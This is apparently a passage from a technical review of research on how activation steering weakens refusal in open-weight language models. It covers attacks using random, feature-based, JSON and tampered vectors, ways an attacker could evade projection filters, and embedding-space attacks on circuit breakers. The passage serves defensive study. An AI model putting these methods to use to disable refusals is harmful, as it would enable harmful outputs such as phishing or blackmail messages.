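A provider could calculate this similarity before allowing a vector, which takes much less computation than testing thousands of answers. But each line is fitted to only nine vectors, and the researchers did not test whether it predicts the effect of a new one. Overlap with a single refusal direction also can't fully explain the shift, since subtracting the refusal component from the vectors left most of it in place. Hawasly and Boughorbel, among others, found several distinct refusal directions, and *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors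 Is Separable and Reducible* traces the loss of safety to a part of the vector that contributes little to the intended trait.

At negative strengths, the effects roughly reversed. A slider that allows both positive and negative strengths will therefore often weaken refusal at one end, even when the trait itself makes the model more cautious. Banning negative strengths would not solve the problem, because sycophancy and openness weaken refusal at positive strengths.

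The same vectors changed how often the Qwen models refused harmless requests. Steering toward self-awareness reduced these false refusals, while steering against LGBTQ rights increased them sharply. A customer might welcome fewer false refusals without noticing that the model had also become easier to attack.

### Does the effect grow with model size?

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more susceptible, but their evidence is mixed. Only Qwen2.5 allows a comparison between sizes within one family, and its slope b became steeper with each increase in size under both text attacks. Under the agreeable-opening attack, however, the average shift fell from 20.6 points in the 14B model to 12.7 in the 32B model.

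On plain requests, there was no clear trend with model size. From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, b was −22, −27, −20 and −29, and the largest model had the smallest average shift.

Differences between families also complicate the claim. Under the agreeable-opening attack, three models with about 7 billion weights had very different values of b, with −37 in Llama-2, −82 in Gemma and −125 in Qwen2.5. The larger Qwen models also had lower attack success rates before steering, which left more room for an increase. Four sizes of one open model are too few to predict how a much larger closed model would behave.

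### Random directions and innocent features

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered models with random directions, which have no intended meaning. In the latest version of the study, from February 2026, they tested 1,000 such directions on each of the 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests. The models refused every request without steering, but with it Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time on average and Qwen2.5 7B 3.8%. Rates ranged from 1% to 13% depending on the model and the request.

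An automatic judge classified the answers and counted incoherent ones as safe. People checked 100 answers that the judge had labeled harmful and agreed with 94 of the labels. The steering vectors were large, at least half as long as the model's average activation, but at the strength used for Llama, the model's MMLU accuracy fell by less than 1%.

The team then tested 1,000 features from the autoencoder Goodfire had published for Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire had already removed features it considered toxic, so this was close to a direct test of blocking the harmful features and allowing the rest. The average rate of harmful answers was again 4.6%. Of the 1,000 features, 817 made the model answer at least one harmful request and 353 made it answer at least five. The most effective feature, whose label concerned verbs that express possibility, broke 35 refusals. Other highly effective features had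 labels such as "brand identity" and "providing a list of options".

These features were no more dangerous than random directions. In the same model, 387 random directions broke at least five refusals each. But on a single request tested at many strengths, features succeeded 1 to 4 percentage points more often than random directions. The first version of the paper reported an average of 11% for features on Llama and called them more dangerous than random directions, but the revised averages don't support that.

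Overlap with the refusal direction is a poor explanation here. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The 30 most harmful features had an average similarity of only 0.027 to the refusal direction, and because that value is positive, steering with them should if anything have strengthened refusal.

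Korznikov and colleagues conclude that steering interferes with the non-linear processing that produces a refusal. They compared the features with only one refusal direction, so the features might overlap with others. Such overlap would explain little of the effect of random directions, because a random direction's typical overlap with a five-dimensional set of refusal directions would be only about √5/64, or 0.035. An unrelated vector can therefore probably weaken refusal in two ways, either by pushing directly against the refusal direction or by being strong enough to disturb the computation that leads to it. Checking similarity to the refusal direction could catch many vectors of the kind Li and colleagues made, but it would have missed the features that Korznikov and colleagues tested.

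The researchers also tried the "brand identity" feature on Goodfire's hosted service, at its default settings. They published harmful answers to five requests, including ones for a phishing email and a blackmail message. Llama often opened with a disclaimer or presented its answer as fiction, then complied. The researchers had picked this feature because it worked well in their own experiments, and five examples don't give a success rate. They also didn't test Goodfire's safeguards systematically. Still, outside users weakened refusal on a hosted service with an innocuous feature that Goodfire had left available, and if the service filtered the model's outputs, the filter didn't block these answers.

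### The cost of screening every feature

A feature that broke refusals in one category of harm rarely did so in another. Some categories were also far more vulnerable than others. With random steering, Llama answered 13% of requests involving fraud or deception but only 0.1% of those involving sexual content or economic harm.

This makes a quick safety test unreliable. Suppose a feature breaks refusal on 5 of the 100 requests, and a provider screens it with 20 of those requests, chosen at random. There is about a 32% chance that the sample includes none of the five.

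Testing with more requests leads to a different problem, because most features then break at least one refusal. If Goodfire had removed every feature that did, it would have lost 82% of those tested. Removing only features that broke five or more would have removed 35% and left 464 that broke between one and four. The automatic judge may have wrongly counted some of those 464, and such errors matter most for features recorded as breaking only one refusal.

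Korznikov and colleagues consider systematic monitoring practically infeasible. That seems right for all the features in an autoencoder, but a provider could offer only a short menu of them. It could then limit how much each option may weaken refusal, rather than requiring no weakening at all, and rely on other safeguards to handle the remaining failures.

### Compliance, JSON and the first words of an answer

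Steering can weaken refusal even when users have no access to the steering controls. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied a setting in which a developer applies a fixed steering vector to improve a product, and attackers can only send text to the steered model.

The researchers made two vectors from harmless data. For the compliance vector, they paired each of 100 harmless instructions with a short refusal and with a short agreeable opening, then found the direction that separated the two. For the other vector, they compared requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a structured format that software can read. If u is the JSON direction, scaled to length 1, and z is the average component along it when a prompt asks for JSON, the edit is

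h′ = h + (z − h·u) u

This sets the component along u to z, much as feature clamping fixes a feature at a chosen value.

Both vectors worked as intended. Compliance steering reduced refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1% in Gemma 7B, from 9% to 6% in Llama-2 7B and from 2% to zero in Llama-3 8B. JSON steering raised the share of valid JSON answers by 6 to 13 percentage points. But the steered models also answered more of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench than the original models did. Automated attacks on the steered models, which repeatedly rewrite a request based on the model's answers, succeeded more than 80% of the time and in some cases nearly 99%. Those figures combine the effects of steering and the attack, so they overstate the effect of steering alone.

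The compliance result is unsurprising because the compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed. A provider that blocked refusal controls would presumably block it too. A JSON formatting control is harder to justify blocking, since it has no obvious connection to safety and many software developers want it.

Xiong and colleagues attribute both results to changes in the first tokens of the answer. Refusal training disproportionately affects the opening, where a model typically apologises or says that it can't help. A compliance vector makes an agreeable opening more likely, while a JSON vector favours a structured one, which leaves little room for an apology. Once the model has begun an ordinary answer, it tends to continue that way, even if the request is harmful.

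To test this account, the team measured how much steering changed the probabilities for each successive token and found the largest changes in the first few. They also found that steering moved the activations of harmful requests toward those of harmless ones before the answer began. The unusual opening may therefore result partly from the later layers receiving activations that already resemble those of a harmless request.

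Two other results fit this account. Of the conditions Li and colleagues tested, an attack that dictates the opening of the answer produced the largest average shift. In one of the reasoning models discussed earlier, the first sentence of the chain of thought could determine whether the model refused.

A small change in the opening can matter a lot to an attacker who tries repeatedly. Suppose a model fails to refuse 1% of attempts without steering and 5% with it. If the attempts are independent, an attacker with 20 tries has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once against the original model and a 64% chance against the steered one.

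### Vectors from a narrowly fine-tuned model

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* starts with harmful training data instead of harmless traits. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, to behave badly on unrelated subjects too. The paper tests whether a steering vector can have the same effect.

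Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and recorded how its activations differed from the original model's on the same coding requests. They then added the average difference to the original model as a steering vector. The original model had given almost no harmful answers on two public test sets, but the vector increased harmful answers in all 16 categories, including disinformation, illegal goods and economic harm. Vectors from models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also increased harmful answers on both sets.

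The steered model gave harmful answers more often than the fine-tuned model, and fewer of them contained irrelevant code. The effect grew with steering strength up to a point, then declined as the output became incoherent.

This shows that a vector from a narrow subject can weaken refusal broadly, whereas the features Korznikov and colleagues tested mostly affected particular requests. A broad effect is more dangerous but easier to find, because testing even a small sample of harmful requests should reveal it. The study is weaker evidence about accidents, since a customer adjusting tone or format is unlikely to produce an insecure-code vector. Users of a hosted model also usually can't fine-tune a copy and read its activations to make one. The provider can, and if it makes vectors from its own fine-tuned models, flawed training data could cause the same problem.

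### Accidents and deliberate searches

The relevant measure for an ordinary customer is the average effect. A company might choose a feature to improve its brand's style without considering refusal. If its assistant used to refuse every harmful request and now answers 4.6% of them, how much this matters depends on how many such requests users send and how useful the answers are. Because the company will probably keep the same settings for a long time, the provider can test that configuration before launch, including under text attacks.

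Someone who wants to disable refusal can pick the vector that weakens it most, so the average effect understates the risk. In Qwen2.5 14B, the vectors shifted the attack success rate on plain requests by only 3.3 points on average, but self-awareness steering raised it by 38 points. A determined user can also choose a different feature for each request, so features that each work on only a few requests are still a risk.

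The rates for random directions roughly indicate how often such a search could succeed. If each direction has a 13% chance of breaking a refusal, as in the fraud category, then 20 independent tries have a 94% chance of at least one success. At 0.1%, the chance is only about 2%. These figures are not predictions, because real requests within a category will vary. Korznikov and colleagues also report that combining random vectors significantly increased harmful answers to requests that were not used to select the vectors.

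Limiting steering strength would reduce the risk from both deliberate searches and accidents. On the single request the team tested at several strengths, steering with autoencoder features succeeded 1% of the time at the strength used in the main experiment and 0.2% at a weaker setting. Monitoring is more useful against deliberate searches, because few honest customers would repeatedly send the same harmful request with unrelated edits. It is less useful for accidents, because the customer may send nothing suspicious while other people send the harmful requests. However, a customer who has weakened refusal by mistake has no reason to resist a change of settings.

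### Small and older models

All four studies used open-weight models. Much of the evidence on harmless vectors comes from models released in 2023 and 2024, such as Llama-2 and Llama-3. Li and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, and Xiong and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion. Korznikov and colleagues included models with up to 70 billion parameters, but their detailed results are for models with 7 or 8 billion.

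The emergent misalignment study used newer models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3, so newer training does not by itself prevent steering from weakening refusal. But its vectors came from harmful training. None of this shows that a sycophancy or JSON vector would have a similar effect in a current closed model, whose developer may have trained refusal differently.

A provider could test with fairly little effort whether steering for unrelated traits weakens refusal in its own model by repeating the audit by Li and colleagues. Testing nine traits at six non-zero strengths, with 100 harmful requests for each combination, would require 5,400 answers for plain requests and another 5,400 for each text attack.

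## Removing the refusal component from a user's vector

A service that accepts arbitrary vectors has no menu to prune, but it can alter each vector before using it. The projection filter introduced earlier does this by replacing a user's vector v with

v′ = v − (v·r) r

where r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Only the user's vector changes, so the model keeps its own refusal signal. The calculation costs a server almost nothing and doesn't require the provider to know what the user wants. All the tests of it described here used open-weight models with between 2 and 32 billion weights, so they are only indirect evidence about closed models.

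### A vector that passes the filter

Suppose r = (1, 0) and a user submits v = (−3, −4). Then v·r = −3, and the filter gives

v′ = (−3, −4) + 3·(1, 0) = (0, −4)

This vector no longer opposes r. But if the model also has a second refusal direction, r₂ = (0.6, 0.8), then v′·r₂ = −3.2. The original vector's dot product with r₂ was −5, so 64% of the push against r₂ remains after filtering.

The user can also make up for the loss by raising the strength. Multiplying the submitted vector by 5/3.2, or about 1.56, restores the full push of 5 against r₂. A filter therefore needs to be combined with a limit on strength.

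Removing r₂ as well would solve the problem, but removing the two directions one after the other would not. Taking r₂ out of (0, −4) gives (1.92, −1.44), which has a component along r again, because the two directions aren't at right angles. The provider first has to find perpendicular directions b₁, …, b_k that cover the same space and then subtract all the components together:

v′ = v − (v·b₁) b₁ − … − (v·b_k) b_k

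This leaves nothing of the user's vector in two dimensions, but in a model with thousands of dimensions, filtering out a few dozen directions would usually leave most of it. A provider can therefore filter out a long list of directions if it knows which ones to include.

The filter removes the refusal component whether it is positive or negative, so a vector that strengthens refusal loses that effect too. This would prevent customers from strengthening refusal to resist jailbreaks, a use Goodfire suggested. A provider could avoid this by filtering only vectors for which v·r is negative.

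### How much the simple filter helped

Li and colleagues applied the filter to the trait vectors from their audit. It reduced the average shift in attack success rate by between 11% (Qwen2.5 3B) and 25% (Llama-2 7B) of its original size. In Qwen2.5 14B, for example, the average shift under the agreeable-opening attack fell from 20.6 to 17.4 percentage points. The averages count decreases as well as increases, so they also shrink when the filter stops a vector from making the model safer.

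The improvement is small even though the same audit found that overlap with the refusal direction explained most of the differences between vectors in several models. The two results can both hold if r is a good marker for something larger. Suppose every harmful vector is a multiple of −r₂. Its overlap with r is then always 0.6 times its overlap with r₂, so overlap with r predicts the harm perfectly, but filtering out r removes only 36% of it.

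Li and colleagues offer two explanations for what remains. One is that refusal has more dimensions than the filter covers, as Wollschläger and colleagues' cones of refusal directions suggest. The other is that later layers rebuild the component the filter removed. A vector can be perpendicular to the refusal direction where it enters the model and still reduce activity along that direction in later layers.

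A small change to the toy example shows how this could happen. The filtered vector is still (0, −4), but the request now has h = (5, 2), and a later layer adds half of the second coordinate to the first. Without steering, that layer raises the refusal coordinate from 5 to 6. With steering, the activations enter the layer as (5, −2), and the refusal coordinate falls to 4. The filtered vector doesn't change the refusal coordinate where it is added, but after the later layer the coordinate is 2 lower than it would be without steering.

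If every layer were this simple, the provider could calculate the effect in advance and filter out the direction responsible, here a multiple of (1, 0.5). Real layers are non-linear, so the direction that matters may vary between requests, in which case no fixed filter would catch it every time. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) makes a similar objection to projection in general, calling it brittle because "a fixed subspace can be routed around downstream".

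Li and colleagues suggest rebuilding as an explanation but don't measure it in their main experiments. Wollschläger and colleagues provide better evidence with their finding that the perpendicular directions described earlier affect each other in later layers.

### Learning which direction to remove

Two members of the same team then replaced the standard refusal direction with one fitted to each vector. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, start from a random direction u and adjust it until removing it from the steering vector restores refusal without spoiling the trait the vector was made for. The problem is to

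minimise L_safety(u), subject to L_effect(u) ≤ ε₁ and L_false(u) ≤ ε₂

The first term, L_safety, measures how far steering with the filtered vector lowers the probability of typical refusal words, such as "cannot", at the start of answers to harmful requests. If the unsteered model gives word s the probability p(s) and the steered model gives it p*(s), the measure adds up

p(s) · log( p(s) / p*(s) )

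over the refusal words. If steering halves the probability of "cannot" from 0.5 to 0.25, for instance, that word contributes about 0.35. If steering raises it to 0.8, the contribution is about −0.24. The method therefore has an incentive to make the model refuse more than it did before steering.

Two constraints limit this incentive. L_effect measures how much the probabilities of all possible next tokens differ between the filtered and original vectors on prompts that bring out the intended trait, and this difference must stay below a small tolerance. L_false applies the refusal-word measure to harmless requests that sound harmful. Its tolerance is zero, so steering may not make refusal words more likely on average for these requests.

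To handle all three at once, the researchers minimise

L_safety + λ₁(L_effect − ε₁) + λ₂(L_false − ε₂)

Each of the weights λ₁ and λ₂ grows while its constraint is violated and shrinks once the constraint is met. This process is not guaranteed to find the best direction, or even one that meets both constraints exactly, but it came close in these experiments.

Both constraints mattered. With a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in Llama 3.1 8B, the full method kept false refusals slightly below the unsteered level. False refusals rose by 13 percentage points without the false-refusal constraint and by 50 without either constraint. Removing only the effect constraint reversed the vector's intended effect.

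### Results of the learned filter

Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness on JailbreakBench. They sent the harmful requests both unaltered and modified by six text attacks, three of which they hadn't used to fit the filter. The table gives average attack success rates at strength 1. Steering increased the success rate, and the last two columns show how much of that increase each filter removed.

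| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Simple filter | Learned filter | Increase removed, simple | Increase removed, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% | 13% | 184% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% | 45% | 108% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% | 15% | 93% |

For Qwen2.5 7B, steering raised the average attack success rate by 10.5 points, and the simple filter removed 1.4 of them, or 13%. The learned filter removed 19.3 points, leaving the model safer than before steering. The simple filter's worst failures don't show up in the averages. For Llama's most vulnerable combination of trait and attack, the attack success rate was 51.2% with the original vector, 51.4% with the simple filter and 8.3% with the learned one.

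Filtering mostly preserved the intended traits. The filtered vectors had on average 105% of their original effect in Qwen2.5 7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen2.5 14B. On the borderline harmless questions in XSTest, false refusals rose by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model. The method also worked on a vector for shorter answers, a formatting control that an ordinary customer might want. In Qwen2.5 7B, the original vector raised the attack success rate by 8 points on average, while the filtered one lowered it by 12 points and made answers just as short.

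Even after filtering, stronger steering raised attack success more. Li and Kasneci report that the filtered vectors raised it by at most 5 points, even at strength 1.5, but this figure averages over the three traits. At that strength, corrigibility steering in Llama still added up to 12.5 points under one text attack, compared with 47.2 before filtering.

### Removing harm or adding refusal

Li and Kasneci conclude that the harm comes from a separable part of the vector that contributes little to the intended effect. Their results don't fully establish this, because removing a freely chosen direction can also introduce new effects.

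Suppose the first coordinate is refusal, the second is the intended trait, and v = (−3, 4). The simple filter gives (0, 4), which leaves refusal alone. If the method instead learns u = (−0.8, 0.6), then v·u = 4.8, and removing that component gives

(−3, 4) − 4.8·(−0.8, 0.6) = (0.84, 1.12)

The published algorithm then stretches the result to the original length of 5, which gives (3, 4). A vector that lowered refusal by 3 now raises it by 3, with the same effect on the trait. The learned filter may therefore work partly by turning the vector toward refusal, which would help explain why attack success fell below the unsteered level. This can't be the whole explanation, because the filtered vectors reduced the success of most attacks on Qwen2.5 7B at both positive and negative strengths, whereas a simple push toward refusal would become a push away from it when the sign changed.

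A vector that adds some refusal may be acceptable to a provider if false refusals stay low. The added refusal matters more for the theory, because it means good results don't prove that safety and the intended trait occupy separate parts of the vector.

The researchers also tried removing two, four or eight learned directions at once, with no clear benefit. This does not show that refusal has only one dimension. Subtracting a vector's components along several directions is the same as subtracting their sum, which is a single vector. So for any one steering vector, removing a single well-chosen direction can always give the same result as removing several, and the differences between these runs must come from the search. Another steering vector may need a different direction.

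The learned directions differed between traits, with cosine similarities from 0.24 to 0.84. To test whether one direction could work for all traits, the researchers averaged the three directions learned for Qwen2.5 7B and removed the average from a sycophancy vector not used in the fitting. The original sycophancy vector raised attack success by 10.6 points. Removing the shared direction cut the increase to 4.7 points, a 56% reduction, while removing a direction fitted to the sycophancy vector itself brought attack success to 5.5 points below the unsteered rate. The shared direction worked much better than the standard refusal direction had on this model's other vectors, but it was tested on only one new vector.

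### Vectors made from tampered examples

The simple filter did far better in a different setting. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can make small changes to the example texts used to build a steering vector so that it keeps its advertised effect but also weakens refusal. They tested vectors for answering in Spanish, French, lower case and bold type on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tampered vectors had attack success rates of 20% to 55%, while the clean versions stayed below 11% in seven of the eight combinations of vector and model.

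Filtering out the refusal direction closed an average of about 82% of the gap between tampered and clean vectors, while changing the advertised behaviour by at most 9 percentage points.

This result differs from the earlier ones because the harm lies in the component that the tampering added, which the filter removes. The clean vectors were almost perpendicular to the refusal direction, with cosine similarities between −0.10 and 0.10. The tampering was designed to turn them against that direction as far as possible, and it reached similarities between −0.22 and −0.59. For example, if the first coordinate is the refusal component, the tampering turns a clean vector of (0, 5) into (−3, 4), and the filter returns (0, 4).

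An ordinary trait vector causes harm by accident, and that harm need not be limited to the direction a researcher measured. The 82% result is therefore a good reason to filter vectors that customers download from strangers. It is much weaker evidence that filtering works against a customer who chooses a vector with the filter in mind.

### A user who plans around the filter

Someone who knows that a provider removes r can look for a vector that works without that component. Such vectors exist. The filter would not change Wollschläger and colleagues' refusal directions that are perpendicular to r, and it would barely change most of Korznikov and colleagues' random directions.

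None of the filter studies described here tests an attacker who can choose any vector and optimise it against the filter. Li and Kasneci call three of their text attacks adaptive, but these change only the wording of the request and leave the steering vector fixed. Their results show how well a filtered vector withstands other people's attacks on a steered model that a developer has deployed, but they don't cover a user who controls the steering.

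Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested a related defence, in which the provider rejects any vector that points too strongly against refusal instead of filtering it. They repeated the tampering under this rule at five thresholds between 0.05 and 0.30, but only for Llama 3.1 8B and the lower-case answers trait. The attacker never recovered more than 9% of the original gain in attack success. At a threshold of 0.10, the attack success rate was 5.7%, compared with 4.3% for the clean vector and 55% for the unrestricted tampered one.

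That result is strong, but the attacker could only change a few words in each example text and still aimed at the single refusal direction that the provider was watching. A user who can upload any vector faces neither limit and could judge each attempt by whether the model answers. We don't know how much harder a filter makes that search.

Keeping r secret might slow such a user a little, but similar models seem to have related refusal directions. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports that a direction from one kind of model, translated into another model's activation space, disabled refusal there about as well as that model's own direction. This worked in all six pairings tested. Fitting the translation would presumably require activations from both models, so a provider that accepts steering vectors should be wary of also returning raw activations.

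### What a provider would need

The learned filter is the most effective one described here, but it requires a lot of computation. Fitting it to one vector took about 90 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor for the 7- and 8-billion-weight models, and about two hours on a newer processor for the 14-billion-weight model. At 90 minutes each, a menu of 29 options would need less than two days of processor time, but a thousand uploaded vectors a day would need 1,500 processor-hours daily. Users who upload vectors would also lose the quick trial and error that makes steering practical. Larger models would presumably need more processor time.

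The provider also has to know what each vector is for, because the effect constraint depends on prompts that bring out the intended trait. A list of numbers doesn't include such prompts. With an interface like Aleph Alpha's, where users submit pairs of example sentences, the provider could build prompts from those pairs, though a user who wanted to disable refusal could lie about the vector's purpose. For some vectors, keeping the intended effect conflicts with restoring refusal. Xiong and colleagues' compliance vector was meant to reduce refusals, so a filter that fully restored refusal would probably destroy the effect the user wanted.

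Strength limits matter for both kinds of filter. Li and Kasneci fitted their filters at strengths of 0.5 or less, where a model's response is roughly proportional to the strength, and tested them only up to 1.5, so their results don't support using a filtered vector at strength 5. The provider must also apply the limit after any rescaling. In the first example above, stretching the filtered vector from (0, −4) back to its original length of 5 would increase its push against r₂ from 3.2 to 4.

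A provider that allows steering at several layers needs a refusal direction for each one, since the direction changes from layer to layer. A vector that is harmless at one layer may be harmful at another. A user could also split an edit across layers so that each part looks small.

The simple filter has an advantage when a user combines vectors. Because it is linear, filtering two vectors and then adding them gives the same result as adding them and then filtering the sum. The total therefore has no component along r, however many vectors the user combines at one layer. The learned filter doesn't guarantee this, because it fits a separate direction to each vector without accounting for what happens when both vectors are active. A provider would have to fit a new filter to each combination, or use the shared direction and accept weaker protection.

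### Steering toward refusal from the provider's side

Instead of restricting the user's edit, a provider could add an edit of its own. The obvious version, adding the refusal direction to every request, makes a model refuse nearly everything. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, make the added vector depend on the request:

h′ = h + λ Δh

Here λ is the strength and Δ is a matrix that turns one vector into another. The researchers choose Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless requests and close to r for harmful ones.

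They first collect activations from many harmless requests and find the directions in which these activations have almost no component. A matrix P keeps only those directions, so it removes almost all of a harmless request's activation. They then use linear regression to find a second matrix that maps what remains of harmful requests' activations to r. Applying P and then the second matrix gives Δ.

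Suppose harmless requests produce activations such as (0, 2) and (0, 3), which use only the second coordinate. P sets that coordinate to zero, and the second matrix multiplies the result by 0.2. A harmful request with h = (5, 2) then yields r = (1, 0), while the harmless ones yield (0, 0). Real activations don't separate this cleanly, so the method ignores directions that harmless requests use only slightly.

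Sheng and colleagues tested three open models against seven kinds of text attack. They report the share of attacks each model resisted, and the table shows these results as attack success rates. The last two columns give the share of harmless XSTest questions the model answered.

| Model | Attack success, original | Attack success, AlphaSteer | Harmless answered, original | Harmless answered, AlphaSteer |
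|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% | 8.1% | 92.4% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4% | 2.7% | 97.2% | 95.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75.3% | 1.8% | 82.0% | 79.2% |

Adding the refusal direction to every request stopped almost every attack, but Llama then answered only 4% of the harmless questions. With AlphaSteer, scores on two sets of math problems stayed within three points of the original. An earlier method that turns on refusal steering when a request looks malicious scored zero on both sets in all three models, probably because it misclassified the problems as malicious. AlphaSteer's weakest result was on requests written in cipher, 37% of which still succeeded against Llama.

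These attacks changed only the text, but a user who can steer can also change the activations the matrix receives. If the user subtracts 5 along the refusal direction before the provider's step, the harmful request in the toy example becomes (0, 2). The matrix then adds nothing, as it would for a harmless request, so the edit disables both the model's refusal and the defence. As with an activation probe, the provider could avoid this by calculating Δh from a second, unedited run of the request.

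Even then, a user with no strength limit could subtract more than the provider adds. A projection filter would stop the user's vector from cancelling the provider's push along r at the layer where both act. The push could also offset some of what the filter misses. In the toy example, each unit of r adds 0.6 along r₂, so a push of about 5.3 along r would cancel the 3.2 that got through the filter. The push would have no effect along a refusal direction at right angles to r.

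Sheng and colleagues didn't test such a combination, and they list reasoning models and larger models as open questions. They also warn that someone could build the same mechanism with the sign of r reversed, to suppress refusal on harmful requests without affecting harmless ones. Users couldn't do this through a steering interface that only adds fixed vectors, but they could through one that runs their code, as NDIF's does for open models.

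## Testing refusal by attacking activations, and training against it

Filtering users' vectors doesn't make the model itself harder to steer, so a developer can also retrain it to keep refusing when someone changes its activations. To test this, researchers attack the activations, using the model's gradients to search for the change that most favours a harmful answer. An embedding-space attack changes the vectors that represent the input tokens before the first layer, while a latent-space attack changes the residual stream deeper in the model.

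At each input position, a text prompt can use only one of the model's fixed vocabulary vectors, of which there are some tens of thousands. An embedding-space attack can use any vector in the space, so it can produce internal states that no prompt can. This makes the test severe, and a model that fails it may still resist every prompt that anyone writes.

The test comes closest to the real threat when a service lets users upload arbitrary vectors, but even then it gives the attacker advantages that a real user would usually lack. The search uses gradients, which a hosted service normally doesn't return. It can also use a different vector at each of several positions, while a typical steering service adds the same vector everywhere. With 20 positions in a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, the search can adjust 81,920 numbers instead of 4,096. A user with a menu of 29 features can adjust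 only 29 numbers.

### The first embedding-space results

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, proposed embedding-space attacks as a test of safety training in open models. They tested Llama-2, Vicuna, Mistral and Llama Guard, each with about 7 billion weights. They left the harmful request unchanged and added up to 20 artificial token vectors after it, with no limit on their size.

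When the researchers fitted the vectors to one request at a time, the attack succeeded on at least 99.4% of requests in every model. An attack counted as successful if any answer produced during the search was harmful. When only the first answer with the intended agreeable opening counted, Llama-2's rate fell from 100% to 68.5%. The higher rate is the relevant one for a service that allows repeated attempts.

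One set of vectors could also work on many requests. Vectors fitted to a quarter of the harmful requests made Llama-2 answer 93.6% of the others, compared with 88.8% for fine-tuning the model to abandon its safety training. An attacker who found such a set for a hosted model could therefore pass it on to people who couldn't run the search themselves.

These results show that refusal training in the four models failed against an unlimited search. They are less useful for comparing models because nearly every model scored close to 100%.

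### Do activation attacks predict text attacks?

An unlimited search is also a weak test because, with enough numbers to adjust, it can force a model to produce a particular text, in which case the attacker has supplied the answer. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, reduced this problem by requiring each attack to work on any request. They also limited the size of their embedding-space and latent-space changes.

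They compared five text attacks with six attacks on activations or weights. Most of their evidence concerns unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge rather than teach a model to refuse. They tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B, made with eight unlearning methods, on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology.

The original model answered 70% of the questions correctly. The best version from each method scored between 24% and 32%, close to guessing, and no text attack raised any of these scores above 39%. The best attack on activations or weights raised the scores for seven of the eight methods to between 57% and 71%. The eighth reached only 36%, but that model had lost much of its ability to write fluently. Fine-tuning recovered the knowledge especially well, so the scores after these attacks probably overstate what a user could recover by steering alone.

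Versions that were more vulnerable to activation attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks. Che and colleagues then tried a text attack from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the team had not seen. The correlations were weaker, and were clear only for pruning (deleting the least important weights) and fine-tuning on harmless text. Activation attacks are therefore a doubtful guide to unfamiliar text attacks. The 65 versions also provide less evidence than 65 independent models would, because 64 of them are successive stages of eight training runs.

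The team tested refusal on nine versions of Llama-3-8B, one of which its developer had trained to comply with every request. All the safety-trained versions failed under at least one attack. The team found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and that of the five text attacks, though nine models are too few to rule one out. Tampering success did correlate well with the success of a proprietary multi-turn attack from Haize Labs.

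Text attacks and directional ablation seem to exploit some of the same weakness, even if success at one doesn't reliably predict success at the other. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) tested four kinds of text attack on Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. On average, successful attacks pushed the activations against the refusal direction. Resetting the activations' component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests stopped most of the attacks from working. This evidence is much broader than the earlier experiment with a single string on Qwen 1.8B.

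### Circuit breakers

Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to decline, but leaves it able to continue a harmful answer once it has started. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to disrupt the harmful answer itself. Their main method, Representation Rerouting, compares the original model's activations h with the retrained model's activations h′. Training minimises

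ReLU(cos(h, h′)) on harmful answers, and ‖h − h′‖ on harmless ones

The first term pushes the new activations to a right angle with the old ones. For example, if a harmful answer originally produced the activations (3, 4), new activations of (4, −3) would bring the term to zero. The second term keeps the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged. If someone gets past the trained model's refusal, its answer should become incoherent.

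Zou and colleagues tested the method on HarmBench with an embedding-space attack and with an attack that steers along refusal-related directions. The steering attack is close to what a user of a steering interface would do. Schwinn, who led the first embedding-space study, then repeated the embedding test with a colleague. The table combines the attack success rates from both groups.

| Model | Refusal-vector attack | Embedding attack, original test | Embedding attack, repeated test |
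|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.7% | 92.1% | Not tested |
| Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | 6.2% | 15.7% | 100% |
| Llama-3 8B | 91.2% | 80.4% | Not tested |
| Llama-3 8B with circuit breakers | 8.7% | 9.6% | 100% |

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) re-evaluated circuit breakers with a better search and more answers per request. The better search alone raised the attack's success rate on Llama-3 from 9.6% to 51.7%. Generating 20 answers per request, and counting the request as broken if any of them was harmful, raised it to 100%. This shows that the original test had stopped well short of the worst case. It doesn't show that circuit breakers make a model weaker, because the same attack also succeeded every time against three models without them.

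Both papers call embedding-space attacks unrealistically strong, and Schwinn and Geisler say so specifically about proprietary models. That judgement is reasonable if customers can send only text, but harder to defend if the service accepts arbitrary vectors.

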